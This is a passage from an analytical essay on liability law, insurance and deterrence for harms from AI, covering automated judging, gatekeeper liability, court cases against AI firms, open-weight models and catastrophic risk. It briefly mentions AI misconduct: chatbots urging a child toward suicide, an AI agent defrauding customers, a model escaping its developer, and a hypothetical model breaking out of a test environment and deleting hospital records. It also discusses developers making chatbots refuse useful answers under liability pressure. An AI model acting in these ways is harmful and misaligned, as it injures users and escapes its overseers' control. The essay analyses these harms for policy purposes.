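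### Automated decisions

If judges are the bottleneck, AI could do some of the judging. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2026) compares how courts in Brazil, China and the United States are bringing AI into judging, court management and dealings with the public. American courts have begun with supporting tasks, such as sorting cases in Texas, according to Michigan News Source. Shah and Levy note that guidance from 2024 bars federal judges from using AI to draft opinions.

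One promising use of AI is checking default judgments, which courts issue in huge numbers with little time for review. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) presents a tool that looks for missing legal requirements and cites the evidence, then leaves the decision to a staff attorney or judge. The tool would mainly protect defendants from bad claims, which is valuable, particularly if debt buyers use AI to file more of them. It won't get a fraud victim a faster hearing.

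*We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (2025) goes much further, arguing for automated arbitration as predictable, efficient and very cheap. Arbitration requires both sides to agree, so it could settle disputes between a platform and its users, but not a claim against a stranger who made a fake image. Moving a tribunal online also doesn't by itself make it quick. Decisions from the online Copyright Claims Board have taken well over a year on average.

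For compulsory decisions, the US Constitution requires due process, which usually means notice and a fair chance to be heard. Under a 1976 Supreme Court case, *Mathews v. Eldridge*, courts decide how much process is due by weighing what the person stands to lose, the risk of error and the burden on the government. Software could therefore play a larger role in imposing a small fine that is easy to contest than in imposing a ruinous one. beSpacific's *AI Jurisprudence* describes an article on whether the Constitution allows judges to delegate their work to modern AI, a question that earlier scholarship had hardly considered.

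The right to a human hearing again limits enforcement to the number of trials courts can hold. The courts of England and Wales held 54,000 trials in 2025. If one losing party in ten asked for a trial, they could support 540,000 automated decisions a year. If AI made objecting so easy that half of losing parties asked, the figure would fall to 108,000. Content ID avoids this problem only because uploaders dispute so few of its claims.

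### Collection and insurance

AI helps least with collecting judgments. It can draft a request to take money from someone's wages or search public records for property, which would help against debtors who have money and ignore the court. But banks and government departments hold the most useful information, and creditors need legal authority to get it. AI also can't collect from a robocaller who has no money. The quickest way to collect is to have someone solvent hold the money or promise to pay before anything goes wrong.

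*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2024) applies this idea to AI tools that help people sue. In its example, an airline won't refund Joe's $50 ticket. A lawyer would cost $500, so Joe gives up. With a $10 AI adviser he has reason to sue, but if the adviser invents a precedent, a court might order him to pay far more than $50. He could try to sue the adviser's provider, but many providers are small start-ups with few assets, and he turned to AI because he couldn't afford a lawyer.

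Under their proposal, the provider would carry liability insurance that pays users through a simple procedure. The insurer would charge more for a service that makes more mistakes. If one user in 200 suffers a $5,000 loss, the premium must be at least $25 per user. That raises the price of Joe's adviser to $35, so his claim is worth bringing only if his chance of winning is above 70%. If the provider cuts the error rate to one in 2,000, the premium falls to $2.50, and a 25% chance is enough. Joe would have faced the same average loss without insurance, but the price wouldn't have included it.

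This might make small claims safer to bring and so raise p a little. But insurers need reliable data on errors, and a user who loses a case may never learn that the advice was bad. The law may also restrict the services before a market develops. New York legislators were considering a ban on legal advice from generative AI, and an insurer has sued OpenAI for practising law without a licence.

### Cheaper compliance

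AI can also strengthen deterrence by making it cheaper to obey the law. Under the Take It Down Act, a platform that spends $20 on each removal request is better off complying if the chance of a penalty is above about 1 in 2,650. If software cuts the cost to $1, a chance of about 1 in 53,000 is enough, so the FTC could deter the platform with a twentieth of the enforcement.

O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect future AI systems to do much of the compliance work, including testing other AI systems, watching for incidents and reporting them. They cite an estimate that the average firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on tasks related to regulation. They propose "automatability triggers", which would delay a rule until AI tools had brought the cost of complying below a set level. This would spare small firms the cost of a premature rule, but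 it could leave a harm unregulated until the tools improve. Some costs will remain, such as the cost of redesigning an unsafe product.

Cheap compliance matters for firms that would obey the law if doing so cost less than the risk of a penalty, but not for a seller of fake images who never meant to comply. Even if these firms comply, O'Keefe and Frazier think regulators will also need to automate, because an agency that reads automated reports by hand would soon be as overloaded as the courts.

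## Making platforms, deployers and AI developers pay

When xAI restricted image editing in January 2026, it changed what every Grok user could do with a single request, and no court had to identify any of those users. A handful of AI developers and platforms make design choices like this for millions of people. Investigators can easily find these firms, and most of them can pay.

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, defined gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with wrongdoers, such as accountants whose clients commit fraud. He argued that it works under four conditions:

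- Ordinary penalties can't deter the wrongdoers.
- The gatekeepers don't already have enough reason to step in.
- They can stop the misconduct reliably, even if wrongdoers look for another gatekeeper.
- The law can get them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Image abuse clearly meets the first condition. The third is the most difficult for AI, because somebody whom one tool refuses may find another.

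Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) argues that gatekeeper liability is worth having only if it makes deterrence more cost-effective than direct liability would, which is hard to show. It concerns corporate misconduct, where prosecutors can usually find the company and its executives. Direct liability is much weaker against anonymous users, so gatekeeper liability can add more deterrence in those cases.

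Courts and legislators also have to choose which gatekeeper to hold liable. Curl and Rozenshtein start from the least-cost avoider, which is a different party for different harms. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, applied this principle to a US Senate bill that would have made AI providers liable when customers used their tools to break securities law, unless the providers took reasonable preventive steps. A stockbroker seems a better defendant than the provider of a general-purpose model, because the broker has compliance staff and knows what it is trying to do, while the provider would have to guard against every possible securities violation.

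The violator is the obvious least-cost avoider of a deliberate violation, but the law often can't reach them, so it is more useful to compare the parties that liability can influence. For fake intimate images, those are mostly the platforms and the companies behind the tools.

### When a safeguard pays for itself

Suppose a product causes $10 million of harm a year, and a safeguard costing $2 million a year would prevent 80% of it. The safeguard is worth having because it prevents $8 million of harm. But the firm compares the safeguard's cost with the damages it would avoid paying. If the firm expects to pay for a share s of the harm, the safeguard saves it s × $8 million, which is more than $2 million only when s is above 25%.

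| Share of harm the firm pays for | Yearly cost without the safeguard | Yearly cost with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.5 million | $2.1 million |
| 25% | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| 40% | $4 million | $2.8 million |
| 100% | $10 million | $4 million |

The table assumes strict liability, so the firm pays its share of whatever harm remains. Under negligence, a firm with the safeguard would owe nothing for the remaining $2 million of harm, and a firm without it should owe only for the $8 million it could have prevented. The threshold is still 25%, but victims have to prove what the firm failed to do, so they may recover less. If they would recover 40% of their losses under strict liability but only 20% under negligence, the firm would install the safeguard only under strict liability.

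A firm can have a strong incentive to prevent harm even when most victims get nothing. But 25% is far more than the 1.6% of its victims' losses that the fake shop expected to pay. At 1.6%, the safeguard would save this firm $128,000 a year, so the firm wouldn't install it. A class action, a suit by an attorney general or a larger award can raise the share of losses a firm expects to pay. If victims of 5% of the harm recover, awards of more than five times their losses would raise that share above 25%.

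Firms are probably also easier to deter than individuals facing the same expected sanction, because large companies pay lawyers to assess their legal risk. Much of the evidence that deterrence fails concerns people who don't know their risk or don't think about it.

### Negligence and defective design

Negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to American AI developers, according to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. A victim has to show that the developer owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused a foreseeable loss, each of which can be difficult.

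Courts recognise a duty to avoid causing purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. If a carelessly built AI sales agent defrauds a customer, or a chatbot holds sexual conversations with a child, the victim may have no negligence claim against anyone. Ramakrishnan calls this a "remedial black hole". This gap includes much of the harm from deliberate violations that AI makes easy, since these tend to cost people money or humiliate them rather than injure them physically. He proposes a duty for developers to take care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or intentional tort if a person did it.

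A developer may also argue that nobody could have foreseen the exact way its system caused harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on autonomous agents, predicts this defence and argues that accepting it would put responsibility in the wrong place. If the defence worked, a developer would be safer from lawsuits the less it understood its own system.

The cost of proof also reduces what a claim is worth. Suppose a family has a 50% chance of winning $1 million, but needs $300,000 of expert evidence on how the developer trained and tested its AI. The claim is worth $200,000 before other costs, so the developer can settle it cheaply. Ramakrishnan suggests that when a chatbot has plainly malfunctioned, for example by urging a child to commit suicide, the conversation alone should be enough to get the case to a jury. The same claim would then be worth up to $500,000.

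Product liability, which holds manufacturers responsible for defects, avoids some of these problems. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) considers it one of the most promising approaches. But it is less strict than its reputation, because American courts commonly judge a defective design by weighing the product's risks against its usefulness, much as they would in a negligence case. The Cato Institute points out that in most states it also covers mainly physical injury and property damage. No state's courts have clearly settled whether software is a product. *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) proposes different rules for different kinds of AI harm, which looks more realistic than choosing one rule for all of them.

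Until recently, software companies had little to fear from liability. Dean Ball, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes an implicit "liability wall" around software, which companies sell under contracts that disclaim responsibility for almost everything. He thinks this protection is weakening and that AI may end it.

### Where Section 230 stops

Section 230 protects platforms from liability for what their users post, but it may not protect them from claims about their own product design. Snapchat had a filter that displayed how fast a user was moving. Parents sued its maker, Snap, after a fatal high-speed crash, and in 2021 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 didn't block a claim about the filter's design. Snap removed the filter the next month.

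Generative AI companies may have even less protection, because their systems write the text or draw the picture. VandeHei and Allen (2026) predict in *Behind the Curtain* that chatbot makers probably can't rely on Section 230, since it doesn't cover what a platform itself creates. Companies can argue that a user who uploads a photograph and describes the result also contributed to the output. National Law Review's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) identifies *St. Clair v. X.AI*, a suit over deepfake images, as an early case on how far developers are liable for outputs.

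The company whose model made a fake picture may therefore face a design claim, while a social network where a user posted the same picture can still invoke Section 230 against most private suits. The Take It Down Act does require the network to remove the picture on request.

### Knowing about infringement after *Cox v. Sony*

Section 230 doesn't cover copyright, so copyright owners have long sued companies over their users' copying. The U.S. Supreme Court made this much harder in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026).

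Cox is an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Over about two years, an agent for Sony and other music companies sent it 163,148 notices of suspected infringement by its customers. Cox's policy was to send escalating warnings, and a subscriber could be disconnected after 13 notices. It disconnected 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement it identified. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion, or about $6,100 per notice.

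All nine justices agreed that Cox wasn't liable for contributing to the infringement. The seven-justice majority allowed such liability only if the provider encouraged people to infringe or offered a service with no substantial lawful use. Continuing to serve particular customers while knowing that they infringe is not enough. The majority also acknowledged that suing individual infringers "does little to stem the tide", so copyright owners have lost a strong claim against a gatekeeper and are left with weak claims against users.

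Two justices objected to the majority's reasoning. Justice Sotomayor warned that it makes the copyright safe harbour obsolete, because a provider that isn't liable doesn't need protection. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, adds that the majority treated a service like a product. Unlike the maker of a video recorder, who has no further contact with the buyer, an internet provider can learn that a specific customer is infringing and stop serving them.

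The ruling may protect platforms that store users' files less than it protects internet providers. Days later, a federal court in California let a photographer's claims against Twitter proceed. He said that Twitter had ignored more than 100 takedown notices, and the judge noted that Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox*. Internet providers now have very little reason to act on notices, but platforms will still have reason to do so if other courts agree with the California court.

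AI companies have benefited too. Several plaintiffs have dropped claims that AI developers contributed to infringement by others, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Cox Communications decision continues to wipe out contributory infringement claims in lawsuits* (2026) reports. In July 2026 the image company Midjourney asked a judge to reject film studios' contributory infringement claim under *Cox*, according to Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026). A general-purpose image generator has many lawful uses, so its developer probably won't be liable for contributory infringement just because it knows that some customers copy cartoon characters. But *Cox* concerns only liability for other people's infringement, so a developer that copies works itself is as exposed as before.

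### Europe's new rules for defective software

American courts have not settled whether software is a product. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly counts it as one, and this includes AI systems and software that people use online. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law.

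A person injured by a defective product won't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. Once they present a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that seems likely. The manufacturer also owes the victim the same amount even if a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage.

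These rules should increase the share of harm that firms expect to pay for, which determines whether the $2 million safeguard is worthwhile, but they do so only for some kinds of harm. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological damage, property damage and the loss of data that the victim didn't use professionally. It doesn't compensate a shopper whom a chatbot misleads into a bad purchase, or the subject of a fake image who is distressed but has no diagnosable condition. The European Commission also proposed a companion law to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

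### What companies did under the threat of suits

Anthropic made the largest payment so far, $1.5 billion to authors and publishers over pirated books. VandeHei and Allen call it the biggest copyright settlement in history. In June 2025 a judge had ruled that training on the books was fair use, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. The settlement pays about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 works. Statutory damages can reach $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so Anthropic risked owing more than $70 billion.

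The settlement shows that liability can be expensive, but what Anthropic did before the lawsuit is better evidence that liability deters. According to the judge's ruling, Anthropic had become wary of training on pirated books for legal reasons, and in February 2024 it hired a former Google executive to find other ways to get books. It then bought and scanned millions of printed copies. The authors didn't sue until August 2024. The threat of liability therefore explains much of this change, though it came too late to stop Anthropic from downloading the pirated books.

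The cases about children are harder to interpret. In October 2024 a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company almost immediately announced safety measures for minors. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case go ahead, and that November the company barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others.

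A company probably wouldn't give up so many of its young users' conversations without strong pressure, but not all of the pressure came from the lawsuits. In the months before the ban, the FTC demanded information from makers of companion chatbots, California passed a law on them, and US senators proposed banning them for minors. The California law lets injured people sue, so some of the political pressure was also a threat of liability. The company announced its first safety measures before most of this happened, so the lawsuit is more likely to explain those measures than the later ban.

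OpenAI released parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, about a month after the parents of a 16-year-old, Adam Raine, sued over his suicide. The timing suggests that the suit at least sped up the release. But bad publicity might have had the same effect without any prospect of damages, and OpenAI may already have been working on the controls. No public figures seem to show whether the controls reduced harm.

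Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida had sued in June, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". It is too early to say whether these suits have changed anything, but they don't depend on a bereaved family finding a lawyer, and a state is less likely than a family to need a quick settlement.

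A German court ruled in June 2026 that Google is liable for its AI search summaries, even though users can check the answers for themselves. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, cites tests in which about 10% of the summaries were wrong. With more than five trillion searches a year, he calculates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second, assuming every search produces a summary. Most are harmless, but if one in a million led to a valid claim, Google would face 500,000 claims a year.

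Schneier thinks the ruling, if it survives, could be devastating for Google's summaries, but he would welcome it if it forced Google to make such errors exceedingly rare. No change to the summaries can yet be credited to the ruling. Businesses that use chatbots already know the principle. Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and lost a case over a discount the chatbot had wrongly promised.

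### Would developers become too cautious?

A developer that pays for every harm but collects only part of the benefit may withdraw a useful service. Suppose a chatbot's answers about medicine doses earn its developer $3 million a year, are worth another $20 million to users, and lead to $5 million of harm that no reasonable safeguard would prevent. Under strict liability the developer would lose $2 million a year by offering the answers, so it makes the chatbot refuse, and society gives up $23 million of benefits to avoid $5 million of harm.

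Under negligence, the developer has taken every reasonable precaution, so it owes nothing and the answers stay available. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence largely for this reason. He also thinks foundation models, the general-purpose models behind most AI products, make the problem worse because they have so many uses that their developers can't foresee or insure against every misuse.

Shavell proposes combining strict liability with a subsidy for activities that benefit others. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't work here because the developer would receive it whether or not the chatbot answered questions about doses. The government would have to pay for particular answers in particular circumstances, and no agency is equipped to do that.

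A drawback of negligence in this example is that the people harmed bear the $5 million. Negligence also leaves developers some incentive to be cautious, because courts make mistakes and a developer pays its lawyers even when it wins.

Liability can also discourage developers from looking for problems. An internal memo about a risk may protect users if the company acts on it, but may help a plaintiff if the company does not. VandeHei and Allen write that "candor is good for safety but terrible for litigation," and they expect company lawyers to push for less of it. A developer can answer that its warnings and tests show it took care. That is a good defence if the developer fixed what it found, but it gives developers little reason to investigate a danger they might be unable to fix. Ramakrishnan considers this disincentive perverse, because the public depends on developers to discover the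 risks of their own models.

### Blame for other people's crimes

Many people find it unfair to make a company pay for a crime that its customer chose to commit. The Cato Institute adds the practical objection that lawyers will prefer to sue a rich AI provider, so the provider will end up paying for the acts of people who are much more to blame.

Strict liability for all misuse would reach too far. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into someone's cryptocurrency wallet. Few people would want the developer to pay for the theft, and the developer could be sure of preventing it only by making the model teach everyone less.

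Design changes also work better against mistakes than against malice. A warning or a sensible default protects every careless user, and none of them tries to defeat it, but a malicious user will rephrase the request or open another account. A court deciding whether a safeguard was worth its cost should therefore count only the violations it would still have prevented once users tried to get around it.

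None of this justifies a complete exemption. A company selling an image editor that can make a fake nude of anyone in a photograph can predict the misuse and reduce it with a filter. If it leaves the filter out, liability makes it pay for its own carelessness. The user remains liable too, and a law could let the company recover its payment from the user. The company would often fail to collect, but the loss would then fall on a business that could have prevented the harm rather than on the person in the picture.

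In the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball proposes an alternative in which AI systems acting for developers and business customers would negotiate contracts that divide the risk of each use. Developers who took part would be shielded from lawsuits. A hospital might get less protection from the developer than a florist. This could work well between companies, but as one reader replied, the harder cases involve injured strangers who have no contract with the developer. Ball's contracts could include compensation for such people, but somebody would have to represent their interests in the negotiation.

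### Large and small developers

Safeguards have fixed costs, so liability might favour companies that can spread those costs over many users. A negligence rule partly adjusts for this. If a start-up has 1% of the market in the earlier example, its product causes $100,000 of harm, and a $2 million safeguard would prevent $80,000 of it. The start-up could reasonably leave the safeguard out and wouldn't be liable for doing so.

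Legal costs don't adjust in the same way. A case that costs $500,000 to defend is trivial for a large developer but could put a small one out of business even if it did nothing wrong. Ball discusses a compromise in which meeting industry best practices would protect a developer from negligence claims. A start-up that met them could then end a weak case early, unless large companies had written practices that only they could afford. However, a start-up with few assets has less to lose from a large judgment, which gives it an advantage but weakens the deterrent.

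### The Senate proposals

In autumn 2026 several US senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI models when someone misuses the models. They argued that liability would lead companies to do more to prevent cyberattacks by rogue AI agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

A federal law could close some gaps in liability. Product liability applies mainly to things that companies sell or distribute, so it may not cover a model that a developer uses only internally. Ramakrishnan notes that such a model has escaped from an AI company and caused trouble outside it, in the first known case of its kind. A federal law could also settle whether AI is a product. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would let people sue AI developers in federal court on product liability principles. If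 Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

What makers would owe depends on the standard of fault. If they were liable for all misuse, the programming tutor's developer would have to pay for the stolen cryptocurrency. A law that made them liable only for failing to take reasonable care would add less to negligence, but it could still help victims whose losses are purely financial. One advantage of criminal liability is that an executive can't pass a prison sentence on to an insurer. But serious crimes usually require proof that the defendant intended the harm or knowingly ignored a risk, and that would be hard to prove when an agent did something its makers hadn't expected. Written warnings would be the obvious evidence, so the threat of prison could make companies even more reluctant to write them.

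### Models that no company controls

Gatekeeper liability depends on the gatekeeper being able to refuse service. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can filter requests, close accounts and correct mistakes. Some developers instead publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then download the model, remove its safeguards and run it privately.

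Open models make liability less effective for companies that do keep control of their models. Suppose a $2 million safeguard prevents $8 million of harm on a firm's own service, but some of the users it blocks switch to an open model. If half the harm moves with them, the safeguard prevents $4 million of harm overall, which is still more than it costs. If more than three-quarters moves, it prevents less than $2 million and isn't worth its cost. The firm would install it anyway, because its own liability falls by the same amount whether or not the harm moves elsewhere.

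Displacement may well be incomplete, since Civitai's restrictions on models of real people had a measurable effect even though such models were available elsewhere. Running an open model takes some skill and a suitable computer, which probably deters the same idle or impulsive people the old four steps stopped. AI assistants that can install the software for them will lower this barrier.

A developer does control the decision to publish a model. Before release, it could leave dangerous material out of the training data, test how easily people can remove the safeguards, or give the model to those who maintain critical systems so that they can fix weaknesses. In Ramakrishnan's view, negligence law can apply to a careless release, whereas product liability may not if the developer gave the model away. The new European directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial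 activity. Courts have also generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous goods, including guns, strictly liable for what buyers do with them.

A court would have to weigh the benefits of open release, which lets independent researchers study the model and gives a few large companies less control over the technology. A rule that made every publisher pay for every later misuse would probably end open release by developers with assets, while anonymous and foreign publishers continued.

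If the developer of a hosted model loses a lawsuit, it can change the product for every user the same day, but even a well-founded lawsuit can't recall copies of an openly released model. After an open release, the only companies that can still restrict its use are the websites that host modified versions and the businesses that rent out computing power. People can avoid most of these too, because the add-on files that 4chan users share can run on their own machines.

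## Harms too large to pay for, and rules that apply before harm

An openly released model that nobody can withdraw, or one that escapes from its developer's computers, might do more damage than the developer could ever pay for. A company can't lose more than it owns, so damage beyond that amount adds nothing to what it expects to pay.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, modeled accidents in which the party at fault owns less than the harm it might do. A robocaller with $50,000 becomes judgment-proof after paying 100 awards of $500. A large AI company can pay for most accidents in full, so it faces this problem only when the harm is catastrophic.

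### A $10 billion company and a $1 trillion disaster

Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs an AI system that has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. Even if every victim sues and wins, the company can pay only $10 billion, so it expects to pay $10 million a year, or 1% of the harm. A safeguard that costs $50 million a year and halves the risk would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year. But it would save the company only $5 million, so the company doesn't adopt it.

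In practice, the company may give the disaster even less weight than 1%. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that judges sometimes find ways to limit liability they consider enormous or indeterminate. A disaster can also wipe out the expected future profits that make up much of a technology company's value. If a company's value falls from $1 trillion to $200 billion after the disaster, victims can recover at most a fifth of a $1 trillion loss.

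Liability can also fail because a single harm is too large for the company to pay for. After a $1 trillion disaster, the sanction can't exceed what the company owns, even if p, the probability of a sanction, is 100%. Hiring more judges wouldn't help in this case. It can help with congestion, where p falls because there are more violations than the courts can handle.

In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan write that economists have often treated escaping a lawsuit and being unable to pay as one problem. They propose separating the two. The distinction matters for damages multipliers. If the company does $10 million of harm and has a 1% chance of facing a claim, a multiplier of 100 raises the award to $1 billion. The company can pay that, so its expected payment equals the harm. No multiplier works for the $1 trillion disaster, because ordinary compensation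 would already take everything the company has.

The threat of losing the whole company gives a developer a reason to avoid disasters, but not to make them smaller. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion of damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it chooses the more profitable release.

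He thinks negligence works better here because a developer that takes reasonable care can escape liability altogether. In his example, a company with $5 billion of assets could cause $200 billion of harm and can choose among three sets of safeguards. The last two columns of the table below follow from his figures.

| Safeguards | Cost | Chance of disaster | Cost to the company under strict liability | Cost to society |
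|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the company chooses the basic safeguards, although the comprehensive ones are by far the best for society. Under negligence, if courts accept the advanced safeguards as reasonable care, the company pays $50 million for them and owes nothing after a disaster. It expects to pay $60 million with the basic safeguards, so it chooses the advanced ones.

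But if courts require the comprehensive safeguards, the company has to spend an extra $190 million to avoid an expected payment of $50 million, so it goes back to the basic ones. A negligence rule therefore helps, but not enough to get the company to do what society needs.

Liability can make a company more reckless after it has done harm. A developer that expects a judgment to bankrupt it has little left to lose, so before the court rules, it may take further risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. Ramakrishnan finds this particularly worrying in an industry already racing to build more powerful systems.

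### Charging for the disaster before it happens

A court can't collect $1 trillion after a disaster, and if the disaster is human extinction, nobody will be left to sue. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil (2024) proposes collecting the money earlier through punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. When an AI system causes a harm that its developer can afford to pay for, the court would add a sum for the uninsurable harm that the same system might have caused.

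Suppose the $10 billion company's system has a 10% chance each year of an accident that does $50 million of harm, and a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster with the same cause. The expected harm from the disaster is $100 million a year, but the company expects to pay only $1 million of that. A court would charge it the other $99 million by adding $990 million to the compensation for the smaller accident, since that accident has a 10% chance of happening. The company can pay this, and its expected payments would then equal the expected harm.

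Weil would combine this with strict liability, because victims may be unable to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the harm. He says current law doesn't count refraining from building the system as such a precaution. Ramakrishnan disagrees. He cites a Pennsylvania case in which the court said a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use, and he thinks a court could treat the release of a dangerous model the same way.

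Punitive damages of this kind would probably need new legislation, as Weil acknowledges. They now require malicious or reckless conduct, and there is no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be constitutional, and a $990 million award would be about 20 times the $50 million in compensation.

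Readers of Weil's essay raised a harder problem, which is that companies might prevent only the small accidents. If a $5 million patch stops the $50 million accidents but does nothing about the disaster, it saves the company $104 million a year in expected payments. The public then loses the warning those accidents would have given and the chance to charge the company for the larger risk.

Weil replied that courts should award punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the uninsurable risk. He calls this connection elasticity and argues that the formula should give it heavy weight. For example, a chatbot that gives one patient bad medical advice would lead to little or no extra penalty, because a filter on medical answers doesn't make catastrophes less likely. If a model broke out of its test environment and deleted a hospital's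 records, the extra penalty could be large, because better containment would also make a worse escape less likely.

This would remove much of the reward for a narrow patch if courts can judge the connection correctly. Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that nobody has seen, and experts could easily disagree about it by a factor of 100. If the estimate in the example were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the punitive award would be $9.9 billion, almost the company's entire value. At 1 in 100,000, it would be $99 million.

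Weil concedes that his approach would work poorly if small accidents rarely precede large ones, or if AI company leaders don't expect small accidents to come first. Large punitive awards would also give companies more reason to hide accidents. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that fail to look for harms or disclose them. They could also make executives personally liable after a catastrophe if their company had never hired independent experts to investigate such risks. He doubts that any such change could fully remove the incentive not to look for harms.

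### When insurance reduces risk

The law could require a company that can't pay for a disaster to buy insurance covering part of it. Suppose the company with the 1-in-1,000 risk must carry $200 billion of cover. The insurer has to charge at least $200 million a year. If the $50 million safeguard halves the risk and the insurer can verify this, the premium falls by $100 million, so the company now installs the safeguard.

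If the insurer can't tell whether the safeguard works, the premium stays the same and the company has no new reason to install it. For smaller accidents, insurance can make companies less careful. A company that would have paid for a $5 billion accident itself now passes the bill to the insurer, so it may take less care. Economists call this moral hazard. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve incentives when insurers can observe how much care their customers take, and to weaken them otherwise. Requiring firms to own a minimum amount can also shut out firms with few assets whose activities would have been worthwhile.

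*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) collects cases in which insurers did or didn't reduce harm. Some insurers audited their customers, enforced private safety codes or paid for safety research. Others set prices too low to win market share, rewarded customers for ticking boxes, or encouraged them to hide information. Insurers can reduce harm most where other incentives are weak. Buyers may abandon a product that injures them, but they have less reason to abandon one that mostly endangers strangers, so Trout expects insurance to be most useful for catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the customer.

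Trout doesn't expect this to happen in the AI industry without government intervention. His preferred mandate would require the few leading developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. It would encourage them to form a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, and would ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though that company didn't fund the paper.

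A mutual insurer seems promising because each developer would help pay for the others' disasters, so they would all have a reason to inspect one another. But they would have to agree on premiums without any record of past catastrophes, and competitors that meet to set safety terms may be tempted to keep newcomers out. The insurer can run out of money too. If it paid $200 billion and the company paid its own $10 billion, victims of the $1 trillion disaster would recover only 21% of their losses.

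For ordinary injuries, a broad expansion of liability and the insurance behind it could cost people more than it saves them. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, points out that many victims already have health insurance or other cover. If a company's liability insurance pays for the same injuries, customers pay twice, once in their own premiums and again in the price of the product. If strict liability prevented $30 million of injuries a year but added $50 million to the cost of insurance, the people it's supposed to protect would be $20 million worse off. This supports Trout's narrow mandate over a broad one, since hardly anyone has their own policy that would pay out after a global catastrophe.

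### Shavell's four tests

Liability and insurance work only if someone can predict a disaster or pay for it. A rule that applies before harm can require the safeguard directly. Shavell uses four tests to compare liability with such rules, and the results differ between cheap mass violations and catastrophic AI risk.

| Test | Cheap mass violations | Catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | Regulators know enough to write simple rules | Developers know more than regulators, but too little |
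| Could the injurer pay in full? | Platforms usually could, many users couldn't | No |
| Might the injurer escape suit? | Most users do | Possibly, if victims can't prove which system was responsible |
| What does each approach cost to run? | Lawsuits are expensive because there are so many violations | Regulators have only a few developers to inspect, but need expert staff |

Companies usually know more about their products than regulators do, which is a reason to prefer liability to rules. A company facing liability can choose the cheapest way to make its product safe, while a regulator may require a precaution that doesn't work. This advantage is small for fake intimate images, because a regulator doesn't need inside knowledge to see that an image editor shouldn't make fake nudes of strangers.

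For catastrophic risk, the developer's knowledge is a much stronger argument against detailed rules. But Ramakrishnan points out that even developers don't yet understand some of the worst risks, and that the threat of a lawsuit gives them a reason not to investigate. A rule could require developers to run tests and report the results without specifying how to fix any problems they find.

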